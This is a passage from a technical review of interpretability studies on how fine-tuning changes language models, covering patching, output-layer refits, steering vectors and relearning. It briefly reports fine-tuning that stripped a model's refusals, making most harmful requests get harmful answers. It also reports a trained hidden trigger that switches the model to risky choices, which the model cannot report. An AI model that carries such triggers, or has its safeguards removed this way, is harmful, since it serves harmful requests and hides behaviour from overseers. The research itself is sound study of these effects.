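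From layer 25 onwards, copying the whole vector at the last position from a question about another city did change the answer. The last position therefore affects the answer by that layer, but apparently not because the model is still working out the capital from the state's name there. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy at the city's position.

The successful swaps are better evidence than the failed ones. In separate tests with antonyms and translations, swaps of this kind worked at most 7% of the time, while copying the whole vector worked 80% to 88% of the time, so the model was using information that the lens's direction had missed. This is less of a worry for the two-step questions, where the lens could read the state at the last position, but the model might still use the state in a form that this edit doesn't change. The results also come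 from a single small model and from words that are one token long.

These tests did not involve fine-tuning, but they are relevant to interpreting an override. Even if a lens detects the old answer at the last position in the middle layers, the later layers may not use it.

### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock used patching to compare models before and after post-training. His six base models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the German texts came in three sets: 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The models answered "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI), and he took the difference between the log probabilities of the two words as the model's score for each text. From these scores he computed a sensitivity:

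$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}).$$

A $d'$ of 0 is chance performance. A negative value means the model tends to give human texts a higher "AI" score than AI texts. Unlike accuracy, $d'$ doesn't change if a model leans towards one answer for all texts alike.

Probes two thirds of the way through the layers had a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and many were below it. Post-training lowered their sensitivity by an average of 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version. The average decrease was 0.29 when two other wordings of the prompt were included, but sensitivity fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

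Many of the base models judged the texts poorly to begin with, so it would be a stretch to say that post-training covered up good judgment. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so $d'$ mostly reflects small differences in preference behind a constant answer. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, which means much of the decodable information was ordinary vocabulary and style. The probes' success therefore doesn't imply a hidden verdict.

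For two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, Laubrock could compare the base model with the version after supervised fine-tuning, where most of the drop occurred. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from +0.43 to −0.04, or from an AUC of about 0.62 to 0.49. He then built hybrids from the first 8 of its 32 layers and the remaining 24:

| Lower 8 layers | Upper 24 layers from base | Upper 24 layers from fine-tuned |
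|---|---|---|
| From base | +0.43 | +0.59 |
| From fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.04 |

The fine-tuned lower layers reduced the sensitivity in both columns, but the fine-tuned upper layers did not reduce it in either row. The decline therefore came from the first quarter of the network. In OLMo 2, combining the first 6 fine-tuned layers with the base model's upper layers produced the full drop.

One of these hybrids did much worse than either original model, which makes the exact numbers hard to interpret. As a control, Laubrock built the same hybrids for judging whether simple factual statements are true, which fine-tuning had barely affected, and they stayed close to the originals. But the models were good at that task, and a judgment near chance is easier to disrupt. He notes that the right control would be a judgment near chance that fine-tuning had not changed, but he did not run one. On the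 chat messages, using the base model's early layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but using the fine-tuned model's early layers didn't reproduce it.

### Late in the prompt, early in the layers

Patching at layer 16, halfway through Apertus, located the difference between the base and fine-tuned models at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the cue for the answer. Copying the base model's vectors into the fine-tuned model at these positions restored it to +0.41, while copying them at the text's own positions left it at chance (−0.11). Copying the fine-tuned model's vectors in the other direction, at the positions after the text, lowered the base model from +0.43 to −0.42.

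Copying only the last position from the base model did not help the fine-tuned Apertus (−0.08). The information that could restore the judgment was a few tokens earlier, so patching only the last position would have led to the wrong conclusion that nothing from the base model at this depth could restore it.

Laubrock repeated the experiment at 12 depths. In OLMo 2, the text's own positions carried none of the difference at any of them. In Apertus, they carried none from layer 14 onwards, but roughly a quarter to a half in most of the layers below that, depending on the direction of the patch. The instruction before the text carried part of the difference in the lower layers of both models.

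Results from probes trained on the base models are consistent with this account. When Laubrock applied these probes to the post-trained models, their $d'$ fell by at most 0.15 on average at the text's positions, but by 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position in the upper third of the layers. In four of the six model families, even newly trained probes found less information there after post-training for at least one set of texts, so post-training did more than rearrange the information.

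A change in how a model reads out a text can occur in early layers, though it is easy to confuse with a change in the last layers because both affect how information becomes an answer. The readout begins as soon as the question's positions attend to the text, which they can do from the first layer of a transformer. If training alters which features of the text these positions pick up in layers 3 to 8, every later layer works from the altered selection. The change is then late in the prompt but early in the layers, which is the most natural interpretation of the Apertus results.

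However, patching doesn't show which computation made the difference, because the vectors at layer 16 include everything that the layers below contributed, as with the attention heads that Prakash and colleagues copied. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Patches from a specialised model into its base show where information takes effect during a run, but finding which weights training changed to produce that effect takes a different kind of test.

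### Negated statements

Laubrock found the opposite effect of post-training on a different judgment, whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes on the last position perfectly separated true from false statements in all six base models. Yet OLMo 2's base model had a $d'$ of 0.80 in its answers and Apertus's had −0.88, and both almost always output "False". Supervised fine-tuning raised these values to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest the test could measure.

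Laubrock took a probe trained on statements without a negation and applied it to negated ones. In these base models, it ranked the negated statements backwards. The probe seems to have detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements in the right direction.

The hybrids placed this repair mostly in layers 9 to 16. Patching then showed that the two models had arrived at it differently. For OLMo 2, the table gives the share of the repair that the base model gained from the fine-tuned model's vectors at one set of positions:

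| Layer | Positions of the statement | Positions after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Copying only the fine-tuned model's layer-12 representation of the statement into the base model produced most of the repair. The base model's later layers could therefore already handle a correctly represented negation, and fine-tuning OLMo 2 largely changed the representations those layers receive. The result was similar when the question came after the statement (75% at layer 12), so the fine-tuned model had not simply learned to process the statement differently after seeing the question.

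In Apertus, copying the internal states at the statement's own positions transferred at most 23% of the repair, while copying those at the positions after it transferred 96% by layer 10. In two Gemma 3 models, copying the states at the statement's positions transferred at most 19% in one and 45% in the other, though both base versions rarely gave either of the two answer words. By the middle of the network, the positions after the statement carried nearly all of the repair in all four models.

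The probes at the last position could not have revealed the change in OLMo 2, because they were perfectly accurate before and after fine-tuning and were applied at a different position from the one where the change began. Laubrock first patched only layers 8 and 16, which also missed most of the change. For a third judgment, whether hotel reviews were genuine, the effects were small and he couldn't locate them clearly.

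### Two thousand labelled examples

To find out why post-training helped with one judgment and hurt the other, Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus. He found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI. He then tested whether authorship examples matter by training OLMo 2's base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations, adding 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts for some versions. The labels were correct, random, or based on a stereotype, with the more formal texts labelled as AI. The table gives the average $d'$ over three training runs.

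| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels | Formality labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on three sets of texts but pushed them below chance on the chats. Training on an unrelated yes-or-no question about the same news texts had almost no effect on the three original sets, so practice at answering doesn't explain the gains. Probes fitted on the base model still worked at the text's positions after training. Their performance dropped much more at the last position, and it dropped most in the models trained on correct labels.

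The result on the chats apparently arose because training taught the model to answer from a signal that the base model already represented, even where that signal was misleading. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model to recognise AI-written news. On the chats, the probe tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones ($d' = -0.44$), because the features that mark AI news often mark human chat messages. After training on correct labels, the model's answers to individual chats followed this probe closely, with a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Classifiers based only on word patterns in the news predicted the answers less well.

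A probe trained on the chats themselves still reached 1.32 in the fine-tuned model, even though the model's answers were below chance. All the added labels were correct. A gap between probe and answer can arise because a model has learned a rule that generalises badly, so these two results do not show on their own that training taught the model to suppress the truth.

The experiment doesn't explain the decline in the released models. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone left OLMo 2's judgments close to its base model's, whereas its official fine-tuning, on about 940,000 conversations, made them clearly worse on two of the three original sets.

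### When noise restores the answer

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, tested how much the recovery of an old answer depends on what the copied state contains. This matters because patching results often suggest that an answer recovered by copying a state must have been there all along. He changed only the prompt. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B attempted school mathematics problems both normally and after misleading material, such as worked examples with wrong labels or a distracting riddle. He kept only problems that a model got right normally and wrong with the misleading material. While the model wrote its first token in the misled run, he replaced the last position's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from the normal run.

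He then repeated the patch at the same layer with a random vector of matched spread, a vector of zeros, and a vector from a different layer of the normal run. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the model recovered the right answer.

| Model and misleading material | Problems | Normal run | Random | Zero | Other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, wrong examples | 22 | 45.5 | 36.4 to 50.0 | 40.9 | 13.6 |
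| Qwen, riddle | 100 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama, wrong examples | 100 | 70 | 52 | 52 | 12 |
| Llama, riddle | 100 | 45 | 42.3 | 31 | 50 |

For Qwen with wrong examples, the normal run's vector, noise and zeros all restored the answer about equally often. But 22 problems are too few to show that they are equivalent, and the 95% interval for the real vector's advantage over noise runs from −18 to +27 percentage points. Noise also did about as well as the real vector on the riddles, where there were more problems. For Llama with wrong examples, the real vector had a clear advantage of 18 points, although Tai tested only one random seed. Noise still restored 52% of the answers.

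Noise contains no answer to a mathematics problem. It probably works by wiping out the misleading signal at that position, so that the model can solve the problem again from the text still in the prompt. The selection of problems also helps, because every misled answer was wrong to begin with and a disturbance could not lower the score. But not every disturbance works, since the figures for vectors from another layer are low.

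In a smaller test with the riddle, Tai copied vectors from the normal run of a different problem. This restored 43% of Qwen's answers, compared with 60% when the vectors came from the same problem. A vector from another problem would not normally contain the right answer, so much of the recovery must have come from the model's processing of the rest of the prompt.

When a patch restores a fine-tuned model's old answer, there are at least three possible explanations. The patch may have brought the answer in from the base model, disrupted the new behaviour so that the model computed the old answer afresh, or removed something that was blocking an answer the model had already computed. Only in the third case was an intact answer present without the patch. Laubrock's patches from base to fine-tuned models can't distinguish these cases, and he doesn't claim that they do.

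### Controls for a patching experiment

The following checks would rule out many of the weaker interpretations:

- **Content.** Researchers should compare the donor's vector with random vectors of the same size, a zero vector, and a vector from an unrelated prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a refined version, a donor prompt that follows the same rule with different words. If it works as well as the original donor, the specific words didn't matter.
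- **Place.** The same patch should go into other layers and positions. For patches to selected attention heads, the same study also patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions.
- **Direction.** Base states should go into the fine-tuned model and fine-tuned states into the base model. Restoring an old answer and installing a new one can have different requirements.
- **Damage.** The patch should also run on questions that the recipient already answers correctly and on a task that training left unchanged, ideally one of similar difficulty.
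- **Selection.** Researchers should choose the layer on one set of questions and measure the effect on another. When Tai split his problems in half at random, the best layer in one half was also the best in the other at most about half of the time, although in the three settings with clear localisation a broader range of layers held up.

Suppose that copying a vector from an unrelated question into a fine-tuned model restored "cheetah" for the fastest animal, "zebra" for the striped animal, and the correct old answers to many other questions. The vector could not have supplied all of these answers, so the fine-tuned model must still be able to produce them, which would be good evidence that the knowledge survived training. It would not show whether the middle layers had already computed each answer before the patch, or whether the model computed it only after the patch removed the interference.

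## How much of fine-tuning a small added change can reproduce

Stitching and patching analyse a change that training has already made. Researchers can also freeze the base model and train only one restricted kind of change to reproduce the fine-tuned behaviour. If changing only the output layer is enough, the behaviour doesn't require changes to any earlier layer. The base model's last residual vector must already contain the necessary information in a form that a linear map can turn into the right tokens.

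If a small added change reproduces a fine-tuned behaviour, the change is sufficient for that behaviour, but fine-tuning may have produced it in a different way. One could probably get Churina and colleagues' original model to name the tiger as the fastest animal by retraining only its output layer. But Minder and colleagues found that ordinary training on false documents also changes the middle layers, so the retrained output layer would not match what that training did. If the small change fails to reproduce the behaviour, the behaviour may need deeper changes, or the restricted training may have had too little data to produce a change that works.

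### Refitting the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, ran this test with four base models and their chat versions. They kept all the base model's layers fixed and trained an addition $\Delta W$ to its unembedding matrix $W$, so that the scores became

$$(W + \Delta W)\,N(h_L).$$

The refitted model was trained to imitate the chat model by minimising the KL divergence between their next-token predictions on the same text. Imitation was chosen over ordinary fine-tuning so that the refitted model would not pick up knowledge that the chat model lacked. The training text came from about 3,100 questions in four benchmarks, and the tests used other questions from the same benchmarks.

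The table gives the share of the chat model's improvement over its base model that the refit reproduced, calculated from the reported scores.

| Base model | Refusing harmful requests | Avoiding toxic text | Truthful answers | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 100% | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 100% | 74% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 38% |

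The refit reproduced nearly all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, but a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on both tests, so these results don't show that the refit model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The truthfulness scores come from only 100 questions. The gap in mathematics is better established because it was measured on 1,319 problems. LLaMA2 13B got 6.6% of them right before the refit and 22.6% after, while its chat version got 32.4%.

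There was no separate score for style, but most of the tokens that the refit changed affected how the response was organised. For example, a solution opened with "To find" where the base model would have started a heading. The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response. The refit removed nearly all of the difference there, but less of it at later positions.

A new output layer can improve a model's mathematics by changing how the response begins, even though it computes nothing new about the problem. Once the response begins "To find the total cost", the unchanged layers take those words as input and are more likely to continue with a step-by-step solution.

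The refit fails on one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bakery problem that requires adding $204, $160 and $330. The refitted model set out all the steps correctly but gave the total as $894, while the chat model wrote $694. When the researchers gave the base model the chat model's text up to the first digit of the total, it also ranked 8 above 6. The refit reproduced the layout of the solution but did not correct the base model's arithmetic error. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from reasoning and from combining information across the text, which need changes in the layers themselves. That is plausible, but a few worked examples can't show that it accounts for the whole gap, and a refit trained on more problems might have closed some of it.

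The test measures whether a change is shallow in location and readout, not whether it is small, since the output matrix of LLaMA2 7B has about 131 million entries (32,000 rows by 4,096 columns). Chen and colleagues fitted new late layers to find out whether any would suffice, whereas Zhou tested the ones that training had produced in OpenMath2.

In a second version, the correction took only the base model's highest logits as input, so the researchers could attach it to other models. They extracted it from LLaMA2 7B and its chat version, then fine-tuned the chat model on data that broke its refusals. The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful response rose from 0% to 96%. Attaching the correction reduced that share to 8%, and accuracy on general exam questions fell by only one percentage point. A change at the output alone can therefore restore a lost behaviour. This doesn't show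 that the old refusal mechanism had survived inside the damaged model, since the researchers had saved the correction beforehand and supplied it from outside.

### A single vector at the last layer

A steering vector is a much smaller change, a single fixed vector that researchers add to the residual stream at a chosen layer, whatever the text. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, published in 2025, reported that training such vectors alone could match full fine-tuning on standard mathematics benchmarks. Both approaches used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

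In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) then trained a vector at one layer at a time to find out what each vector does. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 27.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, sampling its tokens | 14.3% | 0% |
| Base model, always taking the most probable token | 24.8% | 36% |
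| Vector at layer 27 (the last) | 29.4% | 51% |
| Vector at layer 26 | 36.9% | 77% |
| Vector at layer 16 | 40.1% | 87% |
| Vector at layer 4 | 36.7% | 76% |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9% | 97% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 100% |

In the second row, the base model achieves more than a third of the gain without any training, when it stops sampling less probable tokens. The same step closed two thirds of the gap in the other model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Some of what reinforcement learning adds here may just come from choosing the more probable tokens more often.

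The vectors at layers 4 and 26 did about equally well, so a good score at one layer can't show where full fine-tuning made its change.

The last-layer vector is the easiest to explain, because no layer comes after it. Leaving aside the final normalisation, a vector $s$ adds a constant $b_t = w_t \cdot s$ to the logit of each token $t$. The new probability of that token is then

$$p'_t = \frac{p_t\,e^{b_t}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{b_j}}.$$

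The bias is the same at every position, but it mostly matters where the favoured token was already a realistic candidate. Suppose the vector adds 2 to the logit of "To" and nothing to the others. If "To" had a probability of 10%, it rises to 45%, but a probability of 0.01% rises only to 0.07%.

In Qwen, the token that best matched the trained vector was "To". On 1,000 problems, the vector raised the probability of "To" mainly at the start of the response. Sinii and colleagues then left the base model unchanged and added "To" to the end of every prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. Most of the vector's benefit thus comes from one word that gives the original model a better opening to continue from. The change is shallow both in where it is made and in how little of the response it directly alters.

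Llama showed the same pattern more weakly, with "Step" as the favoured opening. When the model always took its most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, probably because the vector keeps affecting later positions where it isn't needed.

### One layer earlier

The vector at layer 26 passes through one more layer, which consists of an attention step followed by an MLP. To find out which step mattered, Sinii and colleagues added the same vector at different points inside that layer. Adding it after the whole layer reduced the accuracy gain in Qwen to about that of the last-layer vector. Adding it between the attention step and the MLP preserved more than half of the gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama, so much of the vector's effect depends on the MLP.

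Attention played a limited part in Qwen. Changing the vectors that determine where a head attends had little effect. The rest of the gain came back when the steering vector entered the value path of one particular head, which carries the information that the head copies. This path can only pass on another constant. If a head gives weight $a_j$ to position $j$ and copies a vector $v_j$ from it, adding the same vector $c$ at every position produces

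$$\sum_j a_j (v_j + c) = \sum_j a_j v_j + c,$$

because the weights add up to 1. The result is the same as adding a suitable vector after the attention step. Sinii and colleagues trained such a vector directly, and it did as well as the original. In Llama no single head explained the remainder, but a vector trained after the attention step again matched the penultimate one.

The MLP makes this vector more flexible than the one at the last layer. Its hidden units respond non-linearly, so the same added vector can switch on a unit in one context and have no effect in another, even with attention patterns largely unchanged. Besides the opening "To", the penultimate vector promoted words about the working, such as "calculations" in place of "solution". It also favoured line breaks and the marks that start a Python comment.

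Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found a similar dependence on depth across mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. They trained fixed vectors to imitate models that had gone through reinforcement learning. With one vector at each of several layers, the base model recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. A single vector worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output.

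LoRA and full training still worked when restricted to the same late layer, so the late layers themselves weren't the problem. A fixed vector added there can't vary with the input. Cai and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the vector's strength depend on the residual vector at each token while keeping its direction fixed. Results improved at all four late layers they tried. A control with the same number of trained parameters but a constant strength did not reproduce the improvement.

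A fixed vector added in a late layer applies the same correction to every question, apart from the limited selectivity that comes from the softmax. An override that needs different late corrections for different questions therefore requires either late weights that respond to the input or a change in earlier layers.

Cai and colleagues also found that different changes to the same model can give similar results, which is a good reason not to equate a successful vector with the change that training made. They trained one set of vectors on a science benchmark, then another set at right angles to it, and so on. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy, and the eighth still reached 62.0%. The vectors did much worse when the teachers had not gone through reinforcement learning, and in some settings the model broke down. The high recovery rates may not hold for fine-tuning in general, and none of these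 experiments implanted a false answer.

### One constant vector with wide effects

Some fine-tuned models can apply what they learned far beyond their training examples. For instance, a model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and various real cities might later be able to name the city behind the code. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to combine facts that no single prompt contains. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) found that a steering vector can produce this behavior, even though it looks like the result of a deep change.

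Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on several tasks. In one, they trained the model to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios that never used those labels. The model could later describe itself accordingly as risk-seeking or cautious. In another, it trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could later state the formula.

To make the change easier to study, the researchers trained LoRA on only one layer at a time and recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In nearly every comparison, the absolute cosine similarity between two added vectors was close to 1. The LoRA matrices could have added 64 independent directions, but they mostly used one. Minder and colleagues found a similar constant trace on unrelated text, though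 here the researchers also tested whether it explains the generalisation.

They extracted the shared direction, scaled it to the LoRA addition's average strength, and added it to the original model as a fixed vector. On the function task, this also produced the generalisation, though less reliably than LoRA. Steering vectors they trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks.

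Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents concepts such as caution, and that many of its later computations use them. Pushing the model towards one of these concepts at a single point then affects every later computation that uses it. Such a change is very small but still carries over to new kinds of question, so a change's small size is not evidence that it is narrow.

The best layer for the change was not late either. In a model with more than 40 layers, it was layer 22 for the risk task, 15 for the city task and 2 for the function task. Late layers did badly on the function task. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the caution vector extracted for the risk task, it pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". The vectors for the other tasks did not point towards related words in this way, so a lens could easily have missed them.

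A fixed vector can even produce conditional behaviour. In a fourth task, the model had to choose the risky option only if a trigger appeared earlier in the prompt. The researchers added the same trained vector at the last position whether or not the trigger was present, and the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to make the last position attend to the trigger if there is one. When the researchers restored the original attention queries at that position in every layer, the effect disappeared.

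The constant-vector account has limits, however. In the city and function tasks, each trained vector was constant but was added only at the tokens of the code name. LoRA on all layers produced almost no out-of-context reasoning in those two tasks, possibly because it overfitted, so the account describes one-layer LoRA, which worked better. On the trigger task, neither LoRA nor the vector enabled the model to report that it had a trigger. Training runs with different random seeds also produced quite different vectors for the same function, which is further evidence that a working vector need not match the one another training run would find.

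### Separating old and new contributions at every layer

All of these experiments replace fine-tuning with something simpler. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, instead split up what the actual fine-tuned model does on a given prompt. Let $f_\ell^{\text{base}}$ and $f_\ell^{\text{tuned}}$ be the functions that layer $\ell$ computes in the two models. Nuti and colleagues run the fine-tuned model and, at every layer, give its current residual vectors to both versions of the layer. This yields a pre-training component $P_\ell$ and a fine-tuning component $F_\ell$:

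$$P_\ell = f_\ell^{\text{base}}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad F_\ell = f_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(h_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell^{\text{base}}(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Together they make up exactly what the fine-tuned layer adds, so the final vector is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_\ell P_\ell + \sum_\ell F_\ell.$$

TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, is the relative size of the second sum at the last position:

$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert \sum_\ell F_\ell \rVert_1}{\lVert \sum_\ell P_\ell \rVert_1 + \lVert \sum_\ell F_\ell \rVert_1},$$

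where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A value of 0 means that the fine-tuning components add up to nothing, and a value near 1 means that they dominate.

To check whether the split captures something that affects the model's behavior, the researchers multiplied every $F_\ell$ by a constant between 0.75 and 1.25. Multiplying by 1.25 made Llama 2 13B agree with Christian beliefs 24% more. TuCo also separated chat prompts from ordinary web text with an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models.

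In a plain comparison of two models, a late layer's output may differ only because its input does. The split avoids this problem by giving both versions of the layer the same input. But that input already contains the effects of fine-tuning in earlier layers, so the pre-training component can reflect them too. In the invented case from earlier, early layers learn to write information about tigers, and unchanged late layers convert it into the answer "tiger". TuCo counts everything the late layers add as pre-training, even though they would not have favoured "tiger" without the change to the early layers. Its value can therefore be low even when fine-tuning decides the answer.

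TuCo measures how slight the fine-tuning is, based on how much the altered layers directly add to the final vector. It doesn't measure location either, because it adds up the layers' contributions before taking the size of the total. If one layer adds a vector and a later one removes it, the two cancel.

TuCo can still reveal differences that a comparison of final states would miss. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B increasing numbers of refusal examples, followed by a harmless question. The difference between the base and fine-tuned models' final vectors initially shrank, while TuCo increased. Similar final states therefore don't imply that fine-tuning had little effect on the computation.

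### How much information the adaptation needs

For their program-length measure, Vergara-Browne and colleagues take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, and define the task's complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model. The length includes the code and any prompt, training data or added weights that it contains, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. No one can compute the true minimum, so the shortest program that researchers find only gives an upper limit.

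Some of these limits are only a few thousand bits. Without adaptation, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller OLMo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

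The best very short programs consisted mostly of a compressed prompt, which changes no weights. The best medium-length ones contained compressed examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and the longest stored LoRA weights. "Shallow" here means only that the adaptation needs little new information.

By this measure, refitting the output layer is not especially superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried it with OLMo 3 7B on school mathematics, it gave neither a short program nor a high score. They see no reason to restrict the term "superficial" to knowledge that a linear map can read out.

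The answer also depends on the target score. The pre-trained OLMo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best result on the same problems, and the smaller SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the models, so post-training had made high scores reachable with very little extra information. This may be partly because the post-training data included the benchmark's training problems.

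## Training experiments that track behaviour and representations over time

Most of the studies so far compare models after fine-tuning has finished. This makes it hard to tell what fine-tuning removed, because nobody knows exactly what a large base model could do beforehand. Many of Laubrock's base models, for instance, judged authorship poorly. Small models trained on artificial tasks avoid this problem. Researchers write the rules that generate the training data, so they know which ability to look for and can confirm that the model has it. They can also save copies throughout fine-tuning and train a second model that never had the ability. But a model with a few million parameters and a narrow task may not behave like a large language model.

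### Counting one letter by counting another

Jain and colleagues developed the wrapper account from experiments on counting letters. They trained a six-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on several tasks involving strings of the letters a, b and c, including counting how often a given letter occurred. In the most informative condition, 99.9% of the counting examples asked about a and 0.1% asked about b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings in which b occurred exactly once more than a.

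A model can answer correctly on such strings without learning to count b. If $f(x)$ is the number of as in string $x$, the model only needs to compute

$$g(f(x)), \qquad g(n) = n + 1.$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ the wrapper. Given seven a's and eight b's, the wrapped model correctly answers 8, but it also answers 8 given seven a's and three b's. The fine-tuned models fitted this description. They did well on strings with the built-in correlation and badly on strings without it, and their accuracy at counting a's collapsed.

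To find the wrapper, the researchers looked for neurons whose removal should most improve the model's counting of *a*. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model worse at the new task. They could often trace the wrapper to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network, which resembles the usual picture of a late-layer override.

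Choosing which neurons to zero by their effect on the old task amounts to a little training on that task, which makes the old ability more likely to recover. But zeroing a few neurons could hardly create a counting procedure, so much of the original one probably survived fine-tuning.

Linear probes also recovered the number of a's from the fine-tuned models' internal states, in most settings about as well as before fine-tuning. We would expect this if the model still counts the a's and then adds one. Jain and colleagues also tried a more drastic change, training the model to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Probes could still usually recover the number of a's.

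Another test needed no pruning or retraining. During pre-training, the model had learned three symbols that all meant "count", two of which had appeared only with the letter a. After fine-tuning with the main symbol, the model could no longer count a when the prompt used that symbol, but it still counted a perfectly with the other two. This is good evidence that the ability was intact, since the same weights produced both results. However, perfect performance required many examples of counting b in pre-training, and there is little reason for fine-tuning to add a wrapper if the model can already count b.

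### Intact, or just easy to relearn?

Further training on the original task also revived the counting of a. Models that had seen many examples of counting b in pre-training did well on a again within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the wrapper condition, revival took about 3,000 steps, roughly a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a comparison model that had learned to count b but not a. The comparison model also needed the larger of two learning rates. The paper's abstract describes revival after "only a few gradient steps", which understates these figures.

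An ability is intact after fine-tuning if the network still carries out the old computation, so that removing what fine-tuning added would restore the old output. It is easy to relearn if the weights are closer to a solution than those of a model that never had the ability. If retraining quickly restores the ability, that directly supports only the weaker claim that it is easy to relearn. Even this claim requires a comparison with a model that never had the ability, because some tasks are quick to learn for any suitable model.

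Jain and colleagues included such a control in a test with 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them again on stories with twists. The control had never seen a story with a twist before this last step. The table shows how many of the generated stories contained a twist, according to an automatic classifier. The first two rows come from one of the two learning rates tested.

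| Earlier training | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Same, with the instruction "twist" added to some of them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models in the last two rows both start at 12%, so their outputs alone would not distinguish them. The fine-tuned model was 25 percentage points ahead after both 30 and 300 steps, which suggests that something useful had survived. But the control also rose from 12% to 31% in 30 steps, which could easily be mistaken for a revival if we didn't know its history. The figures are also rough. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on as few as 16 stories.

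Zhe Zhou's *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) uses a stricter control for individual facts. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. In the control condition, the model saw both names just as often but never together. In a third condition, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak. Each fact was used in all three conditions across different runs. Zhou then trained all the models on the same stream of new facts until they had partly forgotten the old ones, and retrained them on the correct facts one at a time.

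Models relearned facts faster than they learned control facts in all three training seeds, but the difference was only about 0.7 of an update. A fact from a separate set that the models had never seen took a median of 3.7 to 4 updates to learn, so earlier learning reduced the number of updates by roughly 18%. Models that had learned a wrong element had no clear advantage over the control.

Forgetting was incomplete in this experiment, and the once-learned facts still had a small lead when retraining began. The saving remained after adjusting statistically for that lead, so it is probably real, but most of the apparent speed comes from how quickly the model learns any such fact. If a fine-tuned model recovers "cheetah" after four updates, we would need to know how many updates an equally simple new fact takes.

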